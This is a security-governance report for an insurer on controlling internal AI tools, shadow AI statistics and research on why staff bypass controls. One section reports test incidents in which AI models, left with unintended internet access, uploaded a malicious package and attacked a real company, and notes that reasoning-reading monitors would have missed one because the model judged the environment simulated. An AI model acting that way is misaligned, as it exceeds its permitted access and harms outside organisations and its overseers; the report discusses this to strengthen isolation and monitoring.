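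A short-lived token might not have stopped this attack, because the attacker had nine days to wait for a new one. A rule that a second person must approve, from a separate device, any deployment to the wallet systems would have been harder to get past. The case is a reason for the insurer to treat any internal AI tool that can reach other people's computers as a privileged system, even if only employees can log in to it.

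### When a network is not isolated

Network isolation limits what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs, but only if the isolation is actually in place. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to find a secret on a fictional target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

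Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the model's fictional target.

Anthropic found fault with the models' behaviour, but it believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its first report on them, in July, blamed a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. Each company may have thought the other had cut the connection. Describing the network in a prompt has no effect on the network, so someone has to test it directly.

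The models in Anthropic's test runs were operating without their usual safeguards against hacking and had been told to break into something. The claims assistant is unlikely to behave like this, but a successful injection could still use an open connection to send out policy files. The insurer should block outgoing connections from the assistant's server to all but a short list of addresses, and regularly test the block by having a program on that server try to reach a forbidden address. The test runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an alert on the first unexpected connection could have let someone stop them early.

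Organisations sometimes choose not to isolate a model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Whoever grants such access needs other limits, such as a list of permitted sites and a person watching the run.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this behaviour. But monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Records of network connections are less easily distorted by a model's reasoning.

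### Logging, rollback and shutdown

If the insurer discovers that it paid a fraudulent claim on the assistant's recommendation, it needs the following records, linked by a single reference number, to find out what happened.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Handler, case and time | Who asked for the draft? |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and tools | What was running? |
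| The letter, and every passage placed in the prompt | What did the model read? |
| Each tool call, with its inputs, its result and the credential used | What did the assistant do? |
| Decisions by filters and permission checks | Which control failed to act? |
| The draft, the handler's changes and the approval | What did the handler accept? |
| The payment reference and the payee's account | Where did the money go? |

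The insurer has to keep the assistant's outputs as well as its inputs, because LLMs usually involve some randomness and the same letter may produce a different draft next time. The assistant's account should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them. The log should identify credentials without storing their secrets, because anyone who can read a secret in the log can use that credential.

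Staff also need to be able to search the records. When Anthropic first looked for tests with internet access, it had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. If Anthropic had recorded each test's actual network connections separately, it could have started from a much shorter list.

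Rolling back to the previous model in the registry can take only minutes, but it doesn't bring back letters or payments that have already gone out. Staff should be able to list every draft the faulty version produced, so they can stop any payments still on hold and review the rest.

Shutting a system down can be difficult. Binance suspended withdrawals during the theft, but according to AsiaOne this did not stop every transfer. The company had to create new procedures for revoking the attacker's authorisations while the theft was under way, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

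Closing the assistant's window in the claims application would likewise leave its tokens valid and its queued jobs running. To shut it down, the insurer has to revoke its credentials at the gateway and the database, cancel the queue, and hold any payments based on its recent drafts. Staff should disconnect the server but not wipe it, because it may hold evidence. Handlers need a way to process claims by hand in the meantime, or managers will hesitate to order a shutdown. In a rehearsal, staff can keep sending test requests from the assistant's account after the shutdown order and time how long each system accepts them.

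## How much AI use escapes control

A control protects only the systems that pass through it, so a security team needs some idea of how much AI use bypasses its controls. Published figures for unapproved use range from a fifth of employees to about half. Much of the confusion over these figures comes from people using "shadow AI" for four different quantities.

| Quantity | Example at the insurer |
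|---|---|
| AI use at work | An underwriter shortens a memo with the approved assistant |
| Use through a personal account | A claims handler logs in to a chatbot with a private email address |
| Use against policy | The handler pastes in a claimant's letter, which company rules forbid |
| A resulting security incident | An outsider obtains the letter |

Total AI use and use through personal accounts can move in opposite directions. If the insurer bought every employee a licence for a good approved tool, AI use would jump, but use through personal accounts would probably drop. Using a personal account also doesn't always break the rules. Some companies allow it for harmless tasks, and an employee can break the rules from a company account by entering forbidden data.

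### What Verizon counted on company devices

The annual breach report from Verizon, the US telecommunications company, is the best source for the first two quantities because it draws on records of what people did on their work devices rather than survey answers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on those devices, "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. It defines a regular user as anyone who accesses an AI platform at least once every 15 days, so the figure includes light users.

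Among people who use AI services on company devices, 67% do so from non-corporate accounts, down from 72% the previous year. If these percentages also hold for regular users, the share of all employees who regularly use AI through such accounts still nearly tripled, from about 11% to about 30% (67% of the 45% who use AI regularly).

An account with a company email address may be outside the company's control too. DomainTools, summarising Verizon's 2025 report, reports that another 17% of AI users had signed up with a corporate address but without the company's integrated login. That left only about 11% on accounts tied to the login system, and a company can normally switch off those accounts when an employee leaves.

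Verizon reports that at the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI browser extensions. These extensions often collect what the user is reading, which may include the company's internal pages.

Verizon also analysed 858,440 DLP events involving generative AI tools. Source code was by far the most common type of data, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of events, or roughly 27,000. The AI events seem to make up about a fifth of the 4.28 million events in which employees sent data to an untrusted destination without malicious intent. AI tools were the third most common destination, and their share had quadrupled in a year.

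The number of DLP events doesn't show how many people or breaches were involved. A developer who pastes in code 40 times may generate 40 events, and Verizon's contributors have long found that a small group of employees commits many of the violations. Verizon calls something a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, and an alert doesn't confirm that. The ranking of data types also depends on what DLP can recognise. Source code is easier to recognise than a paraphrased medical report, so the ranking doesn't show that the insurer's handlers leak less than its programmers.

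All these figures leave out personal phones and home computers, so they understate total use. They also end in autumn 2025. Regular use had just tripled in a year, so it is probably well above 45% by now.

### How 45% became a rate of unapproved use

Verdict wrongly reported that the share of employees using shadow AI had jumped from 15% to 45%. The 45% is the share who regularly use AI tools, "authorized or otherwise", as TechTarget correctly reported.

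The mistake is easy to make because Verizon discusses the 45% under a heading about shadow AI. Verizon made the same mistake in the opening summary of its press release for the study, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), where it wrote that use of unapproved "shadow AI" had tripled to 45%. Further down, it correctly described the rise as one in frequent use of AI tools.

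The 45% figure alone doesn't show that any staff broke the rules, because all of those employees could have been using a sanctioned tool. The 67% figure makes that very unlikely, but the share who broke the rules is still unknown because Verizon does not report which of the personal accounts employers had allowed. A board that mistakes the 45% for the share of staff breaking the rules may order the security function to block AI services.

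### What IBM's 43% is a share of

The most quoted source on incidents is the annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. The latest edition, released in July (IBM, 2026), covers 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. It excludes organisations that had no breach, so its percentages do not describe companies in general.

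About one in five organisations in the study reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and 43% reported a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. The two figures cover different events, though people often confuse them, so the second can be larger. For example, a handler who leaks a letter through a personal chatbot account causes a shadow AI incident even though nobody has attacked the insurer's own models.

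Published accounts disagree about what the 43% is a share of. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes it as a share of security incidents. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives it as a share of the sample, and *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), by the security vendor Kiteworks, as a share of breached organisations. The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), supports a share of organisations, because its 20% is the share of "the organizations studied" that said they had suffered a breach due to shadow AI incidents. The 43% is the next value in that series, so it should mean about 259 of the 602 breached organisations.

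It would therefore be wrong to tell a board that 43% of companies have had a shadow AI incident, or that shadow AI causes 43% of breaches. According to ComplexDiscovery, 49% of the reported incidents led to data loss or compromise, 42% disrupted operations, and about one in five ended in a regulatory fine. If each organisation described one incident, about 21% of the sample (0.43 × 0.49) had data lost or compromised through shadow AI.

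The large rise from 20% to 43% is hard to interpret. Ponemon draws a new sample of companies with matched characteristics each year, so the figures don't follow the same companies. Verizon's count of regular AI users also tripled over roughly the same period. With three times as many users, incidents could double even if each user had become less likely to cause one.

Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, about 8% more than the overall average of $4.99 million. This gap is weak evidence that shadow AI itself makes a breach more expensive, because the researchers estimated the costs rather than taking them from company accounts, and the organisations with shadow AI incidents may differ from the rest in size or industry.

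### The comparison that the 92% needs

In the study, 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. A year earlier, IBM (2025) had put the figure at 97%. ComplexDiscovery explains that "access controls" here refers to role-based access, in which permissions depend on a person's job, and multifactor authentication on the models themselves.

The 92% means little without knowing how many of the other organisations also lacked such controls. If 92% of all the organisations lacked them, the victims would be no different from the rest. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. The following table takes the sample as 600 and AI-related breaches as one in five.

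| | Organisations | With an AI-related breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access controls | 360 | 110 | 31% |
| With access controls | 240 | 10 | 4% |
| All | 600 | 120 | 20% |

On these numbers, AI-related breaches were more than seven times as common among organisations without access controls. This comparison is much more informative than the 92%, but there are several reasons to doubt that it measures the effect of the controls.

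The weakest point is that the 40% and the 92% may come from questions with different standards. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) describes the 40% as organisations that used access controls "at all", while the 92% lacked *proper* ones. An organisation that protected one model and left another open could belong to both groups. If 38 of the 110 victims in the first row, about a third, had some controls but not proper ones, they would move to the second row. The rows would then have 72 victims out of 360 and 48 out of 240, which is 20% in each case, and the difference would disappear.

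Respondents also judged their controls after the breach. A company that has had an AI-related breach has good reason to call its old controls inadequate, while one whose breach didn't involve AI may never have examined its controls as closely. This hindsight would raise the 92% even if both groups had started with identical protection.

Studying only companies that were breached can also distort the comparison. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies with access controls suffer an AI-related breach, and so do 20 of 1,000 without, so the risk is the same in both groups. If another 480 companies with controls have some other breach, but only 45 of those without do, a study of breached companies would find AI-related breach rates of 4% (20 of 500) and 31% (20 of 65). Companies with controls might well report more breaches of other kinds, because they tend to be larger and better at noticing intruders.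 But a tenfold difference is hard to believe, so the choice of sample probably explains only part of the gap.

As with security frameworks, careful organisations are more likely to adopt access controls. The most common causes of the AI-related breaches were compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). Multifactor authentication on a model may do little against an attacker who gets in through a trusted plug-in.

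Any companies in the sample that run no AI models bias the 31% in the opposite direction, making it too low, because they have no access controls on models and can't have a breach of them.

Access controls are still worth including, and the insurer's own test of the claims assistant's database account is better evidence for them than the survey. But nobody should promise a board that access controls will cut AI-related breaches from 31% to 4%.

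### What employees admit

AI use that breaks policy is the hardest of the four quantities to measure from records, because a log may record that someone opened a chatbot but not whether a rule forbade it. Researchers mostly ask employees instead.

The largest such survey is a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees surveyed admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports a 2026 survey by the computer maker Lenovo of 6,000 full-time employees at large organisations. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's influence and governance. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees of British and American companies with more than 500 staff, and 49% used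 AI tools that their employer had not approved, according to Williams (2026) in *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*.

| Survey | Question | Answer | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | Have you used AI against company policy? | Almost half | Advice, including on AI |
| Lenovo | Do you use AI outside the IT department's control? | A fifth to a third | Computers and IT services |
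| BlackFog | Do you use AI tools your employer has not approved? | 49% | Software against data theft |

The table paraphrases the questions, which are not equivalent. A tool can be unapproved without being forbidden, particularly where the employer has no rules. In the IBM study, 35% of organisations had no AI governance policy and another 33% were still writing one. An employee at any of these organisations could truthfully say that they had used an unapproved tool and that they had broken no policy.

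BlackFog's other survey answers show that the categories are not clear-cut. Of all respondents, 34% used the free version of a tool that their company had approved. They may have thought of it as approved, while the security function had approved only a paid version with different terms for handling data. Slightly more respondents had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval (51%) than had used unapproved tools (49%), so at least some must have connected an approved tool in an unapproved way, like the administrator who enables an AI feature in the insurer's document system.

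Total AI use is also much higher in the surveys than in Verizon's data. In BlackFog's survey, 86% of respondents used AI for work at least weekly, and in Lenovo's, seven in ten used it at least a few times a week. Verizon's figure was 45%, even with a looser definition of use. Some of the difference is real, since survey respondents can include AI use on their phones. Some may also arise because enthusiasts are probably more willing to complete a questionnaire about AI. If so, the surveys overstate unapproved use as well.

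### Which way the errors run

Sponsorship tends to raise the figures. BlackFog sells software that stops unauthorised data movement, so its market grows with the problem it measures. IBM's findings support the use of identity and encryption products, which it sells. A sponsor can get a high figure without falsifying anything, by defining unapproved use broadly, wording a question so that it is easy to agree, or putting the most alarming of 30 results in the headline. Verizon's press release shows how much a headline can differ from a sound measurement.

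Reluctance to confess biases survey figures the other way, making them too low. An employee who has pasted salaries into a chatbot has little to gain by admitting it, even in an anonymous survey. The effect may be modest for ordinary use, because people don't seem very ashamed of it. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped them work faster, and 21% thought their employer would turn a blind eye. About a quarter of respondents admitted sharing employee data such as names or payroll through unsanctioned tools, and 23% admitted sharing financial statements or sales data. Those shares are more likely to be too low, because people are probably more reluctant to admit the most damaging acts.

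IBM's respondents also had to describe their own organisations' failures, and they could report only the incidents they knew about. ComplexDiscovery puts the share that regularly audited for unapproved AI at 29%, down from 34%. In IBM's 2025 report, the 34% applied only to organisations that had a policy. If the 29% has the same base, fewer than one in ten breached organisations ran regular audits. Some others will have found incidents by other means, but many shadow AI incidents must have gone unrecorded.

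There is no reason to expect the upward and downward errors to cancel out, and averaging the surveys doesn't help because their questions differed. The surveys are good enough to show that unapproved use isn't rare, but an insurer can't use them to work out whether its own rate is 20% or 50%.

A company that wants a figure for its own staff can use a list experiment, which makes it easier to answer honestly because no individual has to confess. Half of the respondents get four harmless statements, and the other half get the same four plus "I have put customer data into an unapproved AI tool". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of staff have done it. But with 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the estimate could easily be 12 percentage points too high or too low, so a small company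 would learn little.

Even if people answered honestly, a survey would reveal little about their reasons, which an Australian study explored through interviews. It might also miss the most dangerous systems. The two analysts who built the claims assistant run a downloaded model on the insurer's own equipment. They need no chatbot account, so they would not appear among Verizon's 67%, and DLP software, which monitors data leaving the company, would have nothing to flag. If asked whether they use unapproved AI tools, they might think of public chatbots and answer no. IBM's figures would include the assistant only if something went wrong and somebody noticed. These numbers mostly cover people typing into other companies' products, so a security team looking for shadow deployments needs technical records of the agents and models running on its own systems.

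## Why business units go around controls

Researchers were asking why employees break security rules long before people used chatbots at work. Most studied passwords, encryption or file access, and they usually looked at individuals rather than departments. Their explanations still fit much of what people do with AI, but the researchers disagree about how much employees are to blame.

### Controls that conflict with the job

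*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) challenged the belief that people break password rules because they are careless. It drew on 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviews with 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

Employees blamed the rules, which failed where they didn't match the way people worked. One employee had to choose a new password every month and could keep up only by writing it down. The technology company required individual passwords for group work, but staff wanted shared ones. Staff at the construction company rejected a group password policy because it covered personal information such as email.

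Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which people who get around one rule lose respect for the others, and security staff conclude that users can't be trusted and add stricter rules that demand more effort. The study also found that employees often misjudged which data was sensitive, partly because security departments told them very little. They treated personnel files as sensitive but often thought customer databases and financial data were less so. At the insurer, a handler who would never reveal a colleague's sick leave might see no harm in giving a chatbot a list of policyholders.

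The effort of following separate rules also adds up. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and concluded that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying. Each person has a limited tolerance for security work, the "compliance budget", and stops complying once it runs out. A claims handler who has already used it up on password resets and a slow remote connection may refuse even a reasonable form for AI tools. Beautement and colleagues advise organisations to use the budget where compliance matters most, though 17 interviews can't show how large it is.

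A larger study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), found that many employees who broke security rules were trying to be secure. It analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they actively protected it. Yet 53 said that security had blocked their main task, 47 that following the rules slowed them down, and 38 that slow IT support had driven them to find their own solutions. Thirteen mentioned people using colleagues' accounts because their own access took too long to arrive. One new team member waited about four months for access and got it shortly before leaving.

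Kirlappos and colleagues call the result shadow security: employees replace an official measure they find unworkable with one of their own. For example, one employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards. Similarly, a claims handler might remove a claimant's name to protect their privacy before pasting a letter into a personal chatbot account, but other details may still identify the claimant.

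These studies agree partly because they come from the same research group. Sasse co-wrote all three and *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), which covers 126 employees' reasons for breaking rules and seems to draw on much the same interviews as the 2014 study. The 118 employees had also volunteered in response to a company newsletter. Their answers are good evidence that unworkable controls cause employees to bypass them, but not of how often this happens.

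### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people are often right to ignore security advice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. If each victim of an attack loses H hours, and some advice reduces the fraction of users harmed each year by Δp, the advice is worth following only if it takes each user less than Δp × H hours a year.

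Much security advice takes users more time than it saves them. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim lost 10 hours clearing up, which averages 2.2 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much time as users would save even if the checks prevented every attack.

Herley disagrees with Adams and Sasse, who wanted security departments to teach users more about the threats. He thinks the experts need educating, because they warn of the worst case, seldom know how often it happens, and don't count the time users spend following their advice. Users have noticed that ignoring the advice usually does them no harm.

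The argument is harder to apply at work. Herley wrote about ordinary internet users, whose banks refunded most of their losses, and added that the paper should not encourage anyone to ignore security policies. When an employee leaks a claimant's letter, the employer and the claimant bear the loss. There is also little data on how often a pasted letter leads to harm, so nobody can yet calculate Δp × H for most rules about AI.

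### What the employee gains and the firm loses

Suppose an underwriter finds an AI tool that saves 3 hours a week, and the firm takes 12 weeks to approve new tools. The underwriter would lose 36 hours by waiting. Using the tool immediately carries a 2% chance of a sanction that the underwriter would find as bad as losing 40 hours, which is an expected loss of 0.8 hours. On average, the underwriter is therefore 35.2 hours better off by not waiting.

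The firm values an hour of work at $60, so it gains $2,160 if the underwriter spends the saved time working. But it also faces a 1% chance of losing $500,000 through a leak, an expected loss of $5,000. The bypass therefore benefits the employee but leaves the firm with an expected net loss of $2,840.

This invented example illustrates why threats often fail. With a 2% chance of detection, the sanction would have to be as bad as losing 1,800 hours, about a year's work, to outweigh the wait. With the 40-hour sanction, the firm would have to catch 90% of offenders. If approval took one working day instead, the underwriter would lose only 0.6 hours by waiting. That is 0.2 hours less than the expected sanction, so waiting would be the better choice, but an application form that took more than 12 minutes would reverse this.

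The firm's expected loss depends on the data the tool handles. If the tool handles only public documents and the worst leak would cost $50,000, the expected loss falls to $500, and the firm gains $1,660 when the underwriter breaks the rule. For a tool like that, the firm's mistake is the 12-week wait. The calculation leaves out claimants, who may suffer from a leak that costs the firm nothing.

An employee who has never heard of anyone being punished may assume the chance of a sanction is zero. By this calculation, even a one-day wait is then too long, and whether the employee complies depends on conscience.

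### How employees excuse a violation

*Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) applies a theory from criminology to employees who break rules. In that theory, neutralisation means finding an excuse that lets someone break a rule without feeling guilty, even though they otherwise accept it. Siponen and Vance described violations to employees and asked how likely they would be to do the same. Employees who accepted such excuses were more likely to say they would break the rule. The table lists some excuses that criminologists have named, with invented examples.

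| Excuse | What a claims handler might say |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "Nobody told me which tools were allowed." |
| Denial of injury | "It only wrote a summary, so no harm was done." |
| Defence of necessity | "I would have missed the deadline." |
| Condemning the condemners | "Security says no to everything." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "The claimant had already waited for weeks." |
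| Metaphor of the ledger | "I follow all the other rules." |

Most of these could also have come from the interviews that Kirlappos and colleagues analysed, where they would count as evidence against the controls. Researchers disagree most sharply on this point. If a handler says that approval takes too long, one school looks for a fault in the approval process and the other in the handler's reasoning. Both can be right, because the handler may be using a real delay as an excuse.

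Siponen and Vance found that employees who agree that breaking security rules is sometimes necessary are also more likely to expect to break them. This correlation doesn't show whether they are making excuses, because an employee who really can't do the job within the rules would give the same answers. A better test is to fix the control. People who broke the rules only to avoid the wait should then comply, while those who were making excuses will keep breaking them and give a different reason.

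### Tests of sanctions and training

According to deterrence theory, people break fewer rules when they expect punishment to be likely and severe. It is one of the theories security researchers have tested most, and Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, describe the results as mixed. National culture may be one reason. In a comparison they cite, the likelihood of punishment mattered more to South Korean respondents and its severity more to American ones.

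Sanctions can deter people somewhat without removing their excuses. Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, asked future auditors about falsifying working papers to hide a security problem, an offence that could end an auditor's career. The prospect of sanctions made them less willing to do it, but some excuses still made them more willing, in particular that a supervisor had applied pressure. Falsifying an audit is much worse than using an unapproved chatbot, and the participants were responding to a hypothetical case. Even so, a warning letter is unlikely to offset a supervisor's pressure if the threat of losing a career doesn't.

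Training has shown more promise when it addresses the excuses. Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020), in *Can Individuals’ Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, ran a field experiment with 80 people at a multinational company. One group received training designed to counter common excuses for weak passwords. Its members became less inclined to use the excuses and more inclined to choose strong passwords, and the effect remained three weeks later.

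The researchers measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did. They also described the design as quasi-experimental, meaning without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Choosing a strong password takes a few seconds, whereas the underwriter waits 36 hours for approval, so training that persuades people to choose strong passwords may do little to persuade them to wait that long.

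Kirlappos and colleagues doubt that enforcement or training works when a control is unworkable. They argue that monitoring everyone is expensive, that a company can't discipline most of its staff, and that employees who already find a rule burdensome see training on it as more wasted time. Their argument is consistent with the calculation for the underwriter, but it is not an experimental result. None of these experiments involved AI tools.

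### What 27 infrastructure operators reported

The most detailed study of the causes of shadow AI comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 people at 27 operators of critical infrastructure, held between December 2025 and April 2026. The participants were mainly executives, senior managers and heads of digital or AI work. Ten of the organisations were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications, and most had between 100 and 5,000 employees.

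Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered what the participants knew about unapproved AI use, what risks they saw in it and what their organisation did about it. Three researchers analysed the first six interviews together to agree on a method, then divided the rest and compared their interpretations as they went.

At 26 of the 27 organisations, participants described shadow AI as common. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people used it. Staff used public chatbots to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and write code. Several participants knew of leaked material, including engineering drawings, draft regulatory submissions and code that contained personal information. They generally considered the leaks minor, and none reported malicious intent.

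The researchers identified seven drivers.

| Driver | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Pressure to be productive | AI saved time on routine writing, and approved tools were slow to arrive |
| Easy access | Staff had free or cheap tools on their phones, tablets and computers |
| Signals from executives | Staff took enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment |
| Poor internal systems | Some databases dated from the 1980s, and approved tools couldn't handle the available data |
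| Gaps in approval | Staff used approved software in ways that nobody had assessed |
| Little shared knowledge of AI | Training covered data handling but seldom mentioned shadow AI |
| Slow planning cycles | Organisations set budgets years ahead, before they knew what they would need |

The first two rows fit the compliance budget and Herley's argument, and the sixth fits what Adams and Sasse found about ignorance. But the researchers asked leaders about other people's behaviour. An employee who uses a chatbot to hide poor writing, or because they enjoy it, might not tell a director. The study also doesn't measure how much each driver contributes.

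The organisations had tried six kinds of control, usually in combination. A few blocked unapproved tools, but more monitored use, and one recorded over 1,300 data loss prevention events in a month. Some displayed warnings or switched off risky features, and some granted exceptions to people who accepted the risk. Many provided an approved substitute, most often Microsoft Copilot, and nearly all relied on training and culture. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was the only system that every organisation blocked, on government advice.

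Approved substitutes reduced shadow AI but didn't end it. One participant said people had started using ChatGPT before the policies were introduced and simply carried on. Others blamed missing features in the approved tool. These answers support both sides of the argument about excuses, since the first describes a habit and the others describe a control that still doesn't fit the work.

Participants across the organisations doubted that strict blocking could eliminate shadow AI. They expected staff to switch to personal devices, where the organisation could not see what they were doing and would have no chance to discuss the risks. This is plausible, but most of these organisations had not tried a complete block. The only organisation that reported no shadow AI credited its early decision to block every unapproved tool. The interviews don't show whether the block worked or staff moved to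 their phones without anyone noticing.

No participant reported a shadow agent. Several were confident that staff were only chatting with public tools, and one said that nobody was building agents "in the dark". But a few described employees who had built their own systems for searching company documents. The organisation found out only when those employees wanted to share their systems, so it would not have noticed anyone who kept quiet. The insurer's directors could have given the same confident answer while the claims assistant was reading letters.

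The choice of participants makes this gap larger. Only one of the 32 worked in a security and risk role, and the study did not recruit front-line staff. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues chose senior people because they could describe policies and controls across a whole organisation, and they acknowledge that they may have missed local practices as a result. The study is therefore much better evidence that ordinary chatbot use is widespread than that shadow agents are absent. It is also limited to three heavily regulated sectors in one country, and the interviews ended in April 2026, so it doesn't cover agents that people have built since.

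### Why whole departments do it

Managers' motives matter more when a department runs its own assistant than when one employee uses a chatbot. The employee can do so without telling anyone, but the department usually needs a manager's consent, some money and access to company data.

A sales director has to meet a revenue target, and a head of claims has to answer letters on time. If 20 claims handlers each save 3 hours a week during the 12-week wait, the department gains 720 hours, worth $43,200. If each handler also adds a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss, the company's expected loss is $100,000. The gain improves the department's results, while any loss will probably fall on the company's legal or security budget. The head of claims can therefore make a choice that helps the department but harms the company, and may never see the expected loss.

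Managers also influence what their staff regard as normal. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, 57 of the 118 employees said that they made sense of security rules by talking to their manager or colleagues, and 29 said that managers decided who could see which data. None of the three managers interviewed had received any security training. The researchers concluded that line managers were complicit in workarounds because they, too, put productivity first. A manager who approves a workaround also gives the team an excuse for it. In the experiment with future auditors, this kind of excuse remained effective even when participants faced the threat of a ruined career.

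Executives can have the same effect on a whole company. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that staff took leaders' interest in AI as encouragement, even where the formal rules were unfinished. Tolerating unapproved tools has a similar effect. One participant expected to block an unapproved tool only after giving staff an approved one. That order is sensible, but in the meantime employees learn that the rule doesn't yet apply.

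Money can matter more than the security review. A department can often pay for a few subscriptions from its own budget, whereas a company-wide tool needs central funding. One participant said that the cost of an approved tool was the main obstacle, and another said that an organisation with five-year plans could not move quickly enough to benefit from new technology. In such a company, the department would still have to wait for funding even if the security review were faster.

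Departments sometimes bypass controls without deciding to. Participants complained that vendors switched on AI features in software the organisation had already approved, mentioned them only in small print, and changed the underlying model without notice. Theories about employees' choices explain little here, because the vendor made the choice. Staff then use the features out of curiosity; one participant described them trying a new one for a couple of days to see what it did.

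Administrators and developers are a special case because they face few technical barriers. Participants described administrators who "can install anything" and did so without asking. For them, approval is only a formality, and they may trust their own judgement of the risk. Speed also makes it easier to go around controls. Bandara and colleagues point out that a developer can connect a program to a new model provider with a single request, far faster than any manual review, but they offer no data on developers' motives.

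Much of this problem predates AI. Shadow IT is the established term for technology that employees obtain without going through the IT department. One of the Australian participants called shadow AI a new variant of the same problem, and most of the literature that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues review describes it similarly. The causes given there are approved tools that lag behind people's needs, slow purchasing, unclear responsibility and overly strict rules. However, much of the research on shadow AI relies on surveys, industry reports and individual incidents, so agreement on these causes is weaker evidence than it appears.

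Several researchers think shadow AI differs from shadow IT in an important way, because an employee can disclose data to a chatbot in seconds without installing anything, and can't easily take it back. This applies to an employee who pastes a letter into a chatbot, but much less to a department that builds its own claims assistant, which has a model file, a place to run and a database account. That department is behaving much like one that built its own customer database 20 years ago.

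### Careless and self-serving bypass

Poorly designed controls don't excuse every violation. One of the employees that Adams and Sasse interviewed used other people's passwords for certain transactions so that those people would be blamed if anything went wrong. In *New Insights into the Justifiability of Organizational Information Security Policy Noncompliance*, Soliman and Mohammadnazar identified nine ways in which employees justified violations, one of which was that they followed their own rules.

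Some people go around controls simply because they are careless. Pressure may give a claims handler a good reason to ask a chatbot for help with one paragraph, but it doesn't explain uploading the whole claim file. Interviews, like surveys, probably understate this kind of behaviour.

An organisation that excuses every violation also changes what its staff consider acceptable. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that leaders often justified tolerating shadow AI by pointing out that nothing terrible had happened. Each harmless violation made the next seem more normal, although nobody had formally decided to accept the risk. A run of harmless violations is weak evidence of safety. If each violation has a 1% chance of causing a serious leak, a company still has about a 61% chance of having no serious leaks after 50 violations.

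Judging people by what they did is fairer than judging them by how they explain it. An employee who asked for a tool, heard nothing for weeks, removed the names from a document and told a manager has exposed a fault in the process. Someone who hid the tool, or kept using it after the company offered a good alternative, has a weaker case. The two analysts who built the claims assistant had a backlog of letters and may have expected a long wait for approval. But they did not tell the security team, so it had no chance to answer quickly.

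## Designing an approval route that people will use

An organisation can respond to unapproved AI by banning the tools, tolerating them and monitoring what people do, supplying a sanctioned tool, or approving each use according to its risk tier. Most organisations mix these responses, and none has strong evidence behind it. There seems to be no controlled study of how an employer's policy changes unapproved AI use. The best available evidence comes from a large Danish survey, a national ban that economists could study before and after, and traffic records from a security vendor.

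### What a ban changes

A ban is quick and easy to announce, and it gives the security team time to think. Many employers first responded to ChatGPT with a ban. Apple, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America prohibited ChatGPT in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Bosses struggle to police workers’ use of AI* (2024).

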